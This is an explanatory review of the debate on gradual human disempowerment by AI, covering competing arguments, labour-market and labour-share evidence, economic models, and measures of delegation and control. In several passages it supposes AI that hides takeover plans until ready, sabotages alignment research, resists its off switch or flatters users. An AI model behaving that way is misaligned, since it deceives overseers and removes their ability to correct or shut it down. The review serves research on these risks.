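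Davidson's main alternative is power concentration, in which a few people gain lasting control over everyone else. Most citizens could lose their influence just as the paper describes, while those who own AI companies or lead powerful governments kept theirs. Davidson cannot see what would then disempower these leaders, since they are few enough to negotiate, deal with each other repeatedly, and could ask truthful AI for advice. In notes described as "very rough", Davidson guesses that disempowerment of everyone, despite solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Disempowerment of everyone and power concentration might feel much the same to most people, but they need different remedies, because rules that keep AI under human control would not stop a small group of humans from controlling everyone else.

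Some of the disagreement also comes from different meanings of "alignment". Kulveit says the argument still holds if each AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It would fail only if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as AI that did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

Kulveit expects the AI systems inside institutions to serve the institution. If a government's AI serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving its decisions without real power over them. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials would not notice they were losing power and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's declared aims, including protecting its people. Kulveit's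 answer relies on the view that leaders already serve their organisations more than they direct them. That is partly true of any large bureaucracy, but leaders sometimes force an organisation to change, and Kulveit's scenario requires them to lose that ability.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might be neither, so refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. Duvenaud would leave that choice to people. If they stay in control, they can give AI a larger role or even leave most of the universe to it, whereas competition might produce a future that nobody wants.

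Despite these objections, Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the argument. In this version, about twenty companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are imperfectly aligned. Customers prefer products that flatter them, and developers stop funding research that would make their own products look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that devotes more than 99 percent of its effort to its own aims and gives the user only a tiny benefit. People who object use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

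Davidson found this more persuasive than expected but still doubts that it would last. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could meanwhile spend years working to improve alignment. If they were reasonably well aligned initially, they would probably make their successors better aligned. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be a power-seeking AI rather than gradual disempowerment. The in-between condition persists only if alignment is too hard for all those systems, or if people choose not to ask for AI that serves their interests.

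### Would AI advisers warn people?

In the comments on the original paper, Ryan Greenblatt objected that if AI becomes as capable as the argument assumes, people could ask it where their decisions were leading. Before adopting a new way of running a company, its board members could ask an AI adviser whether they would lose control. If the answer was yes, they would choose something else. They would not need to care about humanity or coordinate with anyone, because each would have a selfish reason to ask. They could still let AI make the daily decisions, as long as people decided what to do with the profits.

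Kulveit replied that the adviser might not be free to help. A citizen might ask how to stop a slide into disempowerment and learn that it would take a massive reform of the government. But if the government controlled the AI, the adviser might refuse to explain how to achieve that reform and offer mental health advice instead. Davidson describes a commercial version of this problem, in which companies stop selling truthful AI because customers dislike bad news, but thinks it is unlikely to go very far. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and employees of AI companies would have strong reasons to want honest advice themselves.

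Even honest advice may not be enough if following it means losing to a competitor. In one thought experiment from the debate over the paper, two teams compete for a week, and only the more powerful one survives. The first team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people are no longer in control. Greenblatt answered that a well-aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second team and still leave the long-term decisions to people, so the requirement would be almost no disadvantage. This corresponds to the one-year delay in the example of the two firms. If the only way to align an AI is to have people check its work forever, the second team is at a permanent disadvantage.

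AI advisers would therefore help most where people lose control because they don't understand what is happening, and less where people understand it but cannot agree to stop. Governments, for example, have acted slowly on climate change despite decades of detailed scientific warnings.

### Income without autonomy

People can grow richer while losing control, so income is a poor measure of disempowerment. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) suggests a better measure, autonomy, which he defines roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. Economists tend to study small changes under normal conditions, but political power depends on what each side could do in the worst case. For example, moving factories to China made goods cheaper for Americans but left most American military supply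 chains dependent on a rival, which would matter most in a conflict with it.

A family that lived on dividends from AI companies could be in a similar position. It might be richer than any of its ancestors, but if the payments stopped, it could not put pressure on anyone by refusing to work, and it might have no other way to feed itself. By Ngo's definition, the family would have lost its autonomy when it became dependent on the payments, even if they never stopped.

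Ngo's discussion of land taxes shows how this kind of pressure can work without hostility. A community centre that owns its building may need very little income, so it pays little income tax. Under a land value tax, it would owe as much as a profitable business on the same site, and might have to close or move. Duvenaud's group on its acre of land would have the same problem if the machine economy made the land more valuable and the government taxed it accordingly.

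Ngo's brief section on AGI lists economic ideas about AI, such as paying AI systems to cooperate with people, and mostly leaves readers to work out the criticisms. Ngo also concedes that economic thinkers correctly predicted the spread of AI through society and the enormous investment in it. Ngo suggests they may do better in the short term, while institutions are stable, and worse once AI systems can exercise political power. The essay is therefore more useful for defining what people might lose than for predicting whether they will lose it.

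### What could make the loss permanent

Davidson argues that people can safely wait, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and respond with the help of powerful AI. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025), whose mentors on the project included Kulveit and Duvenaud, asks what might prevent them from responding. GideonF assumes that developers know how to build AI systems that switch off when asked, and that these systems broadly do what their owners want, then describes eight ways disempowerment could still become permanent.

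Two of the eight concern the people who hold the off switch. Power may end up with a handful of them, such as the board of a fully automated company or a dictator who no longer needs soldiers. They may also give up the switch willingly, because they believe that AI systems have moral rights or would make better rulers, or because they fear that a rival or a hacker would use the switch against them.

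Others concern changes in the AI, in its legal rights or in what people believe about it. Developers may later build more powerful systems that they cannot align. Systems that happen to interfere with their off switch will tend to survive longer, so selection could gradually favour them even if they have no objection to being switched off. Laws may give AI the right to keep running, to own property or to vote. And if AI systems produce most of the culture, both people and machines may come to believe that human control is undesirable.

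The remaining three come from society as a whole. Organisations that ever switch off their AI may lose to those that never do, so people may keep the power to switch it off but be unable to use it without falling behind. Organisations might avoid this by agreeing to act together, but each would gain by letting the others stop first. Finally, if automated organisations run the food supply and the power grid and no adequate replacement exists, people can regain control only by risking a collapse. Gradual disempowerment supports the weakened-society argument most directly here, because such a society has lost both control and the ability to manage without AI.

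GideonF presents these as simplified scenarios and gives no probabilities. The commenter David Manheim objected that the post never defines the control people are supposed to lose. Even now, a majority of voters in a democracy cannot reliably make a company switch off a data centre, and companies sometimes ignore the law. David Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, replied that gradual disempowerment may well continue older trends, but that Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant.

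Cowen had similarly asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz answered that people can benefit from a system without anyone being in charge of it. People have eventually been able to change or replace institutions that failed them badly enough, because those institutions needed their cooperation. A useful test of permanent disempowerment would therefore be whether people could still replace a system that was failing them, however long it took.

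### Comparison with a sudden takeover

A sudden takeover could take months or less, while gradual disempowerment would take years or decades. The difference in speed may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the gradual process could take five to ten years, and thinks people could pass the point of no return even sooner.

A sudden takeover requires an AI that intends it, whereas in gradual disempowerment people hand most of the control to AI themselves, for ordinary reasons such as lower costs. The resulting weakening of human society is a disaster even without a final attack.

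A misaligned AI planning a takeover has a reason to behave well until it is ready, so the most important warning signs may be hidden. Gradual disempowerment would have public signs, and researchers could track the share of income that goes to wages, how often officials overrule AI advice, and how many essential services people could still run themselves. Many of these signs would also appear in a transition that went well, so they are hard to interpret. For example, an official might rarely overrule an AI because the official has lost real authority or because the AI gives excellent advice.

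To undo a successful takeover, people would have to defeat an AI that had already beaten them. They could reverse gradual disempowerment while they could still run the essential systems or agree to change them, but they might not notice when they no longer could. The researcher known as Davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. If so, people could live in apparent safety for years after their last chance to change course.

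The two dangers may also occur together. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people become partly disempowered and then fail to align a more advanced AI, or face a much faster takeover. His estimate of a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 should therefore not be attributed to gradual disempowerment alone.

The remedies for sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment only partly overlap. Better alignment would address the main cause of a sudden takeover and would help in the gradual case by giving people trustworthy advisers. But alignment alone is not enough if competition pushes people out even when every AI is obedient. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue and sharing the proceeds, and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They also suggest AI delegates to argue for people's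 interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz doubts that the oversight rules would survive competition between countries, and asks what human overseers would add if they knew that the AI understood the decision better.

Other proposals try to spread control more widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, recommends requiring AI developers to let outside companies adjust their models. Customers could then choose a company they trusted to align the AI to their interests, without the security risks of publishing the models in full. Davidson suggests taxing AI to give every citizen a sum of money, which the law would require them to invest, spending only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the government's generosity each year, but they would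 still need the government to respect their property after it had stopped needing their work.

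## Jobs and wages since 2022 as a test of gradual disempowerment

The economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment predicts that employers will want less human labour as AI becomes able to do more work, and that workers will then receive a smaller share of national income. It also predicts that people whose work nobody needs will eventually lose influence over companies and governments. Economists have looked for the first two effects since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly in American data.

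If employment and pay held up in the jobs that AI does best, even after employers had widely adopted it, demand for human labour would not be falling as the theory expects. A steady or rising labour share (the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits) would count against the theory's prediction about income, even if some occupations shrank. The link between work and influence would look doubtful if groups that already live without working, or citizens whose governments don't need their taxes, kept their rights. Weak effects so far would count against the view that the process is already far advanced, but they would not refute the theory, because it concerns AI that can replace people almost everywhere.

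### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of falling demand comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and now covers data up to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, a company that handles payrolls for other employers, to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021. These firms have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do.

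Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employ about 19 percent fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

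Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay has changed little. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this by classifying a sample of conversations with the AI model Claude as either automating a task or helping someone do it. Where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. Where people used AI mainly as an aid, there was no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

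A possible explanation is that AI can replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have little experience. If so, older workers could still be affected later, since firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff.

The numbers are small relative to the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement of workers and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

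### Employment in the whole economy

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studied the mix of occupations instead. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should make up a shrinking share of employment. The lab's first study found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An update on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

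A common way to measure change in the occupational mix is to add up the sizes of the changes in each occupation's share of employment and halve the total. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of all workers and nurses rise from 5 to 7 percent, the mix has changed by 2 percent. But if every occupation lost a fifth of its workers, the mix would not change. A fall in hiring that affects only beginners would also be hard to see in this measure. The Yale result is therefore good evidence against mass replacement in particular occupations, but it doesn't rule out the narrower decline in the payroll data.

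Unemployment among recent graduates is a more direct test of how beginners are doing. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to examine June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included everyone who said they wanted a job, even if they had stopped looking, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either. These findings are consistent with the payroll study if young people who can't find work in exposed occupations take other jobs.

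The newest official figures are also mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell slightly, to 4 percent. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year and hourly earnings had risen by 3 percent before inflation. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment, which would match the payroll study.

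Slow hiring also has other causes. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), tighter immigration rules and retiring baby boomers mean fewer people are looking for work, so some economists think unemployment could stay level with almost no new jobs. AI also creates work. Factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and construction firms added 95,000, partly because of the boom in data centres. Both had cut jobs in 2025.

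Layoffs that employers blame on AI are still a small part of the total. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs announced between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The count leaves out jobs that firms never filled, where the payroll study finds most of the change. It may also include cuts that firms would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

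Employers' accounts suggest a similar division by age. According to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. But among those that had cut jobs because of AI, nearly half said younger workers had suffered more, and only 9 percent said older or more experienced workers had.

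### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging over different groups. A large fall in employment among beginners can disappear in a national total, and gains in one occupation can offset losses in another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Danish and American studies that found no discernible effect on overall employment, but also research on freelancers, who lack long-term contracts. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research on freelancers found that demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

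Measures of "exposure" also differ. Some estimate what AI could do in an occupation, while others record what people use it for. A highly exposed occupation may gain workers if AI makes them more productive and customers then want more of what they produce. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes one study in which more exposed sectors gained employment on average but lost it where AI directly replaced people. The choice of measure matters less for the youngest workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent in each.

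Higher interest rates are a rival explanation, because they discourage hiring and the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the harm that higher rates did to office work.

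Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes much more difference, cutting the gap by about half, to 9 points. The pandemic may have left recent graduates worse prepared, in which case the smaller figure is more accurate. But AI may instead be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Employment data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

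The decline also began too early for AI to explain all of it, as Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). In the payroll data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others during the pandemic and have lost about 30 since mid-2020. About 13 of those 30 points had been lost by November 2022, cancelling the earlier gain, and the other 17 were lost after ChatGPT's release. The timing of the later loss suggests AI may have contributed, but a decline already under way might have continued for other reasons.

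The ADP sample may exaggerate the decline too. Large firms are overrepresented in it, and some young people may have found similar work in small new firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey of households, and those 2 points could be due to chance. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than the rest.

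Most of this research may have come too soon. Goldman Sachs estimates that only a quarter of American business establishments use AI, and Fairlie and Wu think 2026 might be the first year when AI is common enough at work to have a visible effect on graduates. So far, the evidence supports a slowdown in hiring for some entry-level office jobs, but not a general fall in demand for human work. AI plausibly contributed to the slowdown, but its effect hasn't been measured.

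### The falling labour share

The prediction about income fits the data better. Workers received 53.0 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The average for the 2020s was about 55.6 percent, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). At that share, workers would have received about 5 percent more from the same output.

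A broader measure gives a similar result. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of all American income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Small changes in these figures deserve little weight because statisticians revise them often. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 54.1 percent for the first quarter, which later fell to 53.6. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gave a first estimate for the second quarter that was below the current record low. The November release must have raised that estimate to at least 53.0 percent, since it lists the third-quarter figure as the lowest in the series. The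 next revision is due on 8 December.

Hourly compensation rose by 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, so workers are not becoming poorer on average, but output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. If both rates continued for ten years, and the prices of firms' output rose as fast as consumer prices, workers would earn about 10 percent more per hour after inflation, while their share of output would fall from 53.0 percent to about 47.6 percent.

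AI's contribution to the decline is much harder to determine. The labour share was already falling in the 2000s, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies. A boom in AI investment could also lower the labour share by raising chip makers' income before AI replaced many workers. Several theories besides gradual disempowerment therefore also predict the record low.

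### What full automation would do to wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines whether wages could keep rising once AI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines. In its model of such an economy, each task takes some amount of compute (computing power), and the total supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production might be a bottleneck, and live theatre might be supplementary. If only people produced energy, output would stay limited while the rest of the economy grew, and the price of energy would rise until automating its production became profitable. The same happens to every bottleneck in turn. Some supplementary work may stay human, but only because people do it more cheaply than machines could.

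From then on, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves. If replacing an accountant would take compute that could otherwise produce goods worth $60,000 a year, no firm would pay the accountant more than that. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = A × (Q + H), and labour share = H / (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to reproduce everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose Q and H are both 100 at first, so that workers receive half of all income. If Q doubles every two years, it reaches 3,200 after ten years. The economy is then 16.5 times as large, but the labour share is 100 / 3,300, or about 3 percent. Workers earn exactly what they earned before, and the owners of the compute receive all the growth.

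On Restrepo's figures, a labour share close to zero is still some way off. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and matching one person might take between 10^15 and 10^18. Matching all eight billion people would then take roughly 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power that exists now. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 13 to 23 years. It would happen sooner if AI could do a person's work with less computing power than a brain seems to use.

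Restrepo also concludes that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would accept jobs outside it only if those paid at least as well. But the people in this zone would need land and energy, and if AI companies could outbid them, wages could fall below their earlier level. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But the rents would go to landowners, so a tenant who owned no land could still be worse off.

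The guarantee applies to workers as a group, not to each of them. If a lack of compute slows automation, wages change gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, they automate each task as soon as the software works. People who could do something no machine could may have earned a large wage premium, which disappears when software can do their last remaining task.

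Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a less reassuring conclusion in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They assume that automation moves from simpler tasks to more complex ones. Enough human work may always remain for wages to rise forever if there is no limit to how complex that work can be, but wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it. Wages can fall even earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates new uses for them. In Restrepo's model, too, wages could keep rising if some essential job could only ever be done by a person. Restrepo doubts that such jobs exist, since even a human therapist might lose their appeal next to a machine that knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

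Both models concern an economy far more automated than today's, so the current labour share cannot confirm either. But the models do show that wages can rise while the labour share falls towards zero.

### Whether people lose power when nobody needs their work

Restrepo ends by noting that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed." Even then, people could influence governments and companies by means other than their work, and some groups already rely on such means.

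Pensioners are the clearest example. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell found that older Americans became more active in politics as their public pensions grew. The pensions gave them time, money and a common interest to defend, and poorer pensioners, who depended most on the payments, were especially active in defending them. Shareholders can also live without working, and they can vote on who runs a company, sell their shares or sue.

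Both groups, however, live in societies that still need most people to work. Pensioners have working children who expect pensions of their own, and shareholders rely on courts funded largely by taxes on wages. Their experience shows that a person can stop working and keep political influence, but it is much weaker evidence that people would keep that influence if almost everyone stopped working.

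Oil-rich rentier states are a closer comparison, though political scientists disagree about whether oil makes them less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, that they can pay for stronger security forces, and that their economies can grow without drawing people into the education and skilled jobs that help them to organise. All three explanations could apply to a government that relied on taxes from AI companies.

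*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, disputed the finding. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, so comparing them reveals little about how oil affects democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

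Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that oil did become an obstacle to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once governments took over the oil fields, the money went directly to the rulers. If this explanation is right, the danger depends on who controls the income as well as whether the state needs its citizens' taxes.

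Oil states also still need soldiers, police and officials, whom AI might replace. We therefore cannot learn from these studies how a government would behave if it needed none of them. The studies do give some reason to worry more about AI income that goes directly to a ruler than about the same income spread among millions of owners.

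## Delegation to AI and human political control in 2025 and 2026

Statistics on jobs and wages measure how much employers need people, not who makes decisions. A manager can keep a well-paid job while approving whatever an AI system recommends, and an unemployed voter can still help to block a data centre. A test of the political side of gradual disempowerment must therefore examine whether people are handing decisions to AI and whether they could take them back. People would need to keep more than formal authority, which Sienicki and Sienicki warn could outlast real influence.

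### What people delegate in conversations with Claude

The first large-scale evidence on delegation comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million private conversations between consumers and Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when the study appeared in January 2026. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

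The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

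Transcripts rarely reveal what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the AI confirms a user's belief in a government plot, the potential counts as severe. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this still allows the model to rate a case severe when the human rated it moderate.

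About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to lead users to false beliefs. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In another 0.018 percent, about 270, they had acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

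About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Even at the low overall rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs, but users who had acted against their values gave lower ratings. This supports the worry that companies will sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them.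 Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to 360 artificial prompts barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so training with such a model would be unlikely to correct the problem.

In interactions with Claude that users rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so changes in what people talked about cannot explain the whole increase. Vulnerable people may have become more likely to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, but the researchers could not separate these explanations.

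The study is stronger evidence about individuals than about society, because it covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to gradual disempowerment: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI's values shape what those teams produce, important work could drift away from human values. There is little sign of this so far in technical conversations, where rates were low, though coding tasks may raise few questions of value.

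The definition also excludes most lost skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS is not disempowered in this sense, since they still get where they want to go. The lost skill does matter to the weakened-society argument, because the person would need it if the satellites failed. Low rates of disempowerment in the study are therefore compatible with a society that is becoming much less able to manage without AI.

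### Delegation at work and the problem of rubber-stamping

AI companies delegate far more of their own work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The share of code written by AI therefore probably overstates how much of the job engineers had handed over.

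Neither figure measures control directly. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and may see it as valuable help. They are closer to disempowerment if they can no longer predict what a system will do, or if they approve its decisions without really checking them. The post suggests testing whether human overseers check decisions by sending them some that they ought to reject.

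Two officials who each override 1 percent of an AI's recommendations may exercise very different amounts of control. Suppose an auditor slips 50 deliberately flawed recommendations into each official's work, and one catches 45 while the other catches 5. Only the first is exercising much control. A commenter on the post adds that an organisation can fail even when its overseers notice the errors, because it fears legal liability or responds too slowly. A full test would therefore also have to track whether and when somebody acted on each objection.

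### RAND's model of how groups lose control

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have tried to measure control over group decisions. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

The main concept is the decisive coalition, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, as *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) explains. In the usual definition, a coalition C is decisive for option x over option y if

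every member of C prefers x to y ⇒ the group ranks x above y,

whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

In their model, AI can reduce human control in three ways. People may stop taking part in decisions as organisations automate them (disenfranchisement). AI systems may join the groups that decide (AI enfranchisement). AI may also choose which options people see (agenda control).

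A seven-member committee that decides by simple majority illustrates the measures. Any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 35 such coalitions. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the coalitions change as follows.

| People on the committee | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
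| 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The first replacement removes 20 of the 35 human-only coalitions, although people still hold six of the seven seats. The fourth may look no more dramatic than the third, but it matters more because it leaves only three people on the committee. If the committee votes on its own membership, four people who agree can remove every AI member, but three people need at least one AI system to vote with them.

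Agenda control can leave all these numbers unchanged. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a bus line, a tram and a road. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- first councillor: bus, tram, road
- second councillor: tram, road, bus
- third councillor: road, bus, tram

Two of the three councillors prefer the bus to the tram, two prefer the tram to the road, and two prefer the road to the bus. An AI clerk chooses which two options the council votes on first, and the winner then faces the third. If the clerk starts with bus against tram, the bus wins and then loses to the road. Starting with tram against road leads to the bus, and starting with road against bus leads to the tram. If the councillors vote for what they prefer in each round, the clerk can produce any result without having a vote. Any two councillors still form a majority, so counting coalitions among the voters would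 miss the clerk's influence. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options that AI has left out.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If it has only one member, that member is a dictator. But on the usual definition, a jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors. The end state is therefore alarming only in combination with the other measures, which show how many members the coalition has and whether any of them are human. It could also describe a human dictator with obedient AI, in which case power is concentrated but not everyone has lost control.

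Boudreaux gives practical reasons why the end state might be permanent, although the mathematics alone does not make it so. AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of connected decisions could be very expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as war and critical infrastructure. In June 2026, RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply these ideas to new AI models. The mathematical model so far specifies what to measure but does not provide an estimate of how much control people have lost.

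### Attempts to build an index

A single published index would make the trend easier to follow. In the August 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud described a Gradual Disempowerment Index that some of his colleagues were developing. It would turn vague claims about loss of control into concrete questions to which experts and forecasters could assign probabilities. Its developers do not appear to have published any results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform well suited to hosting such an index, listed three indexes in July 2026, covering the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy.

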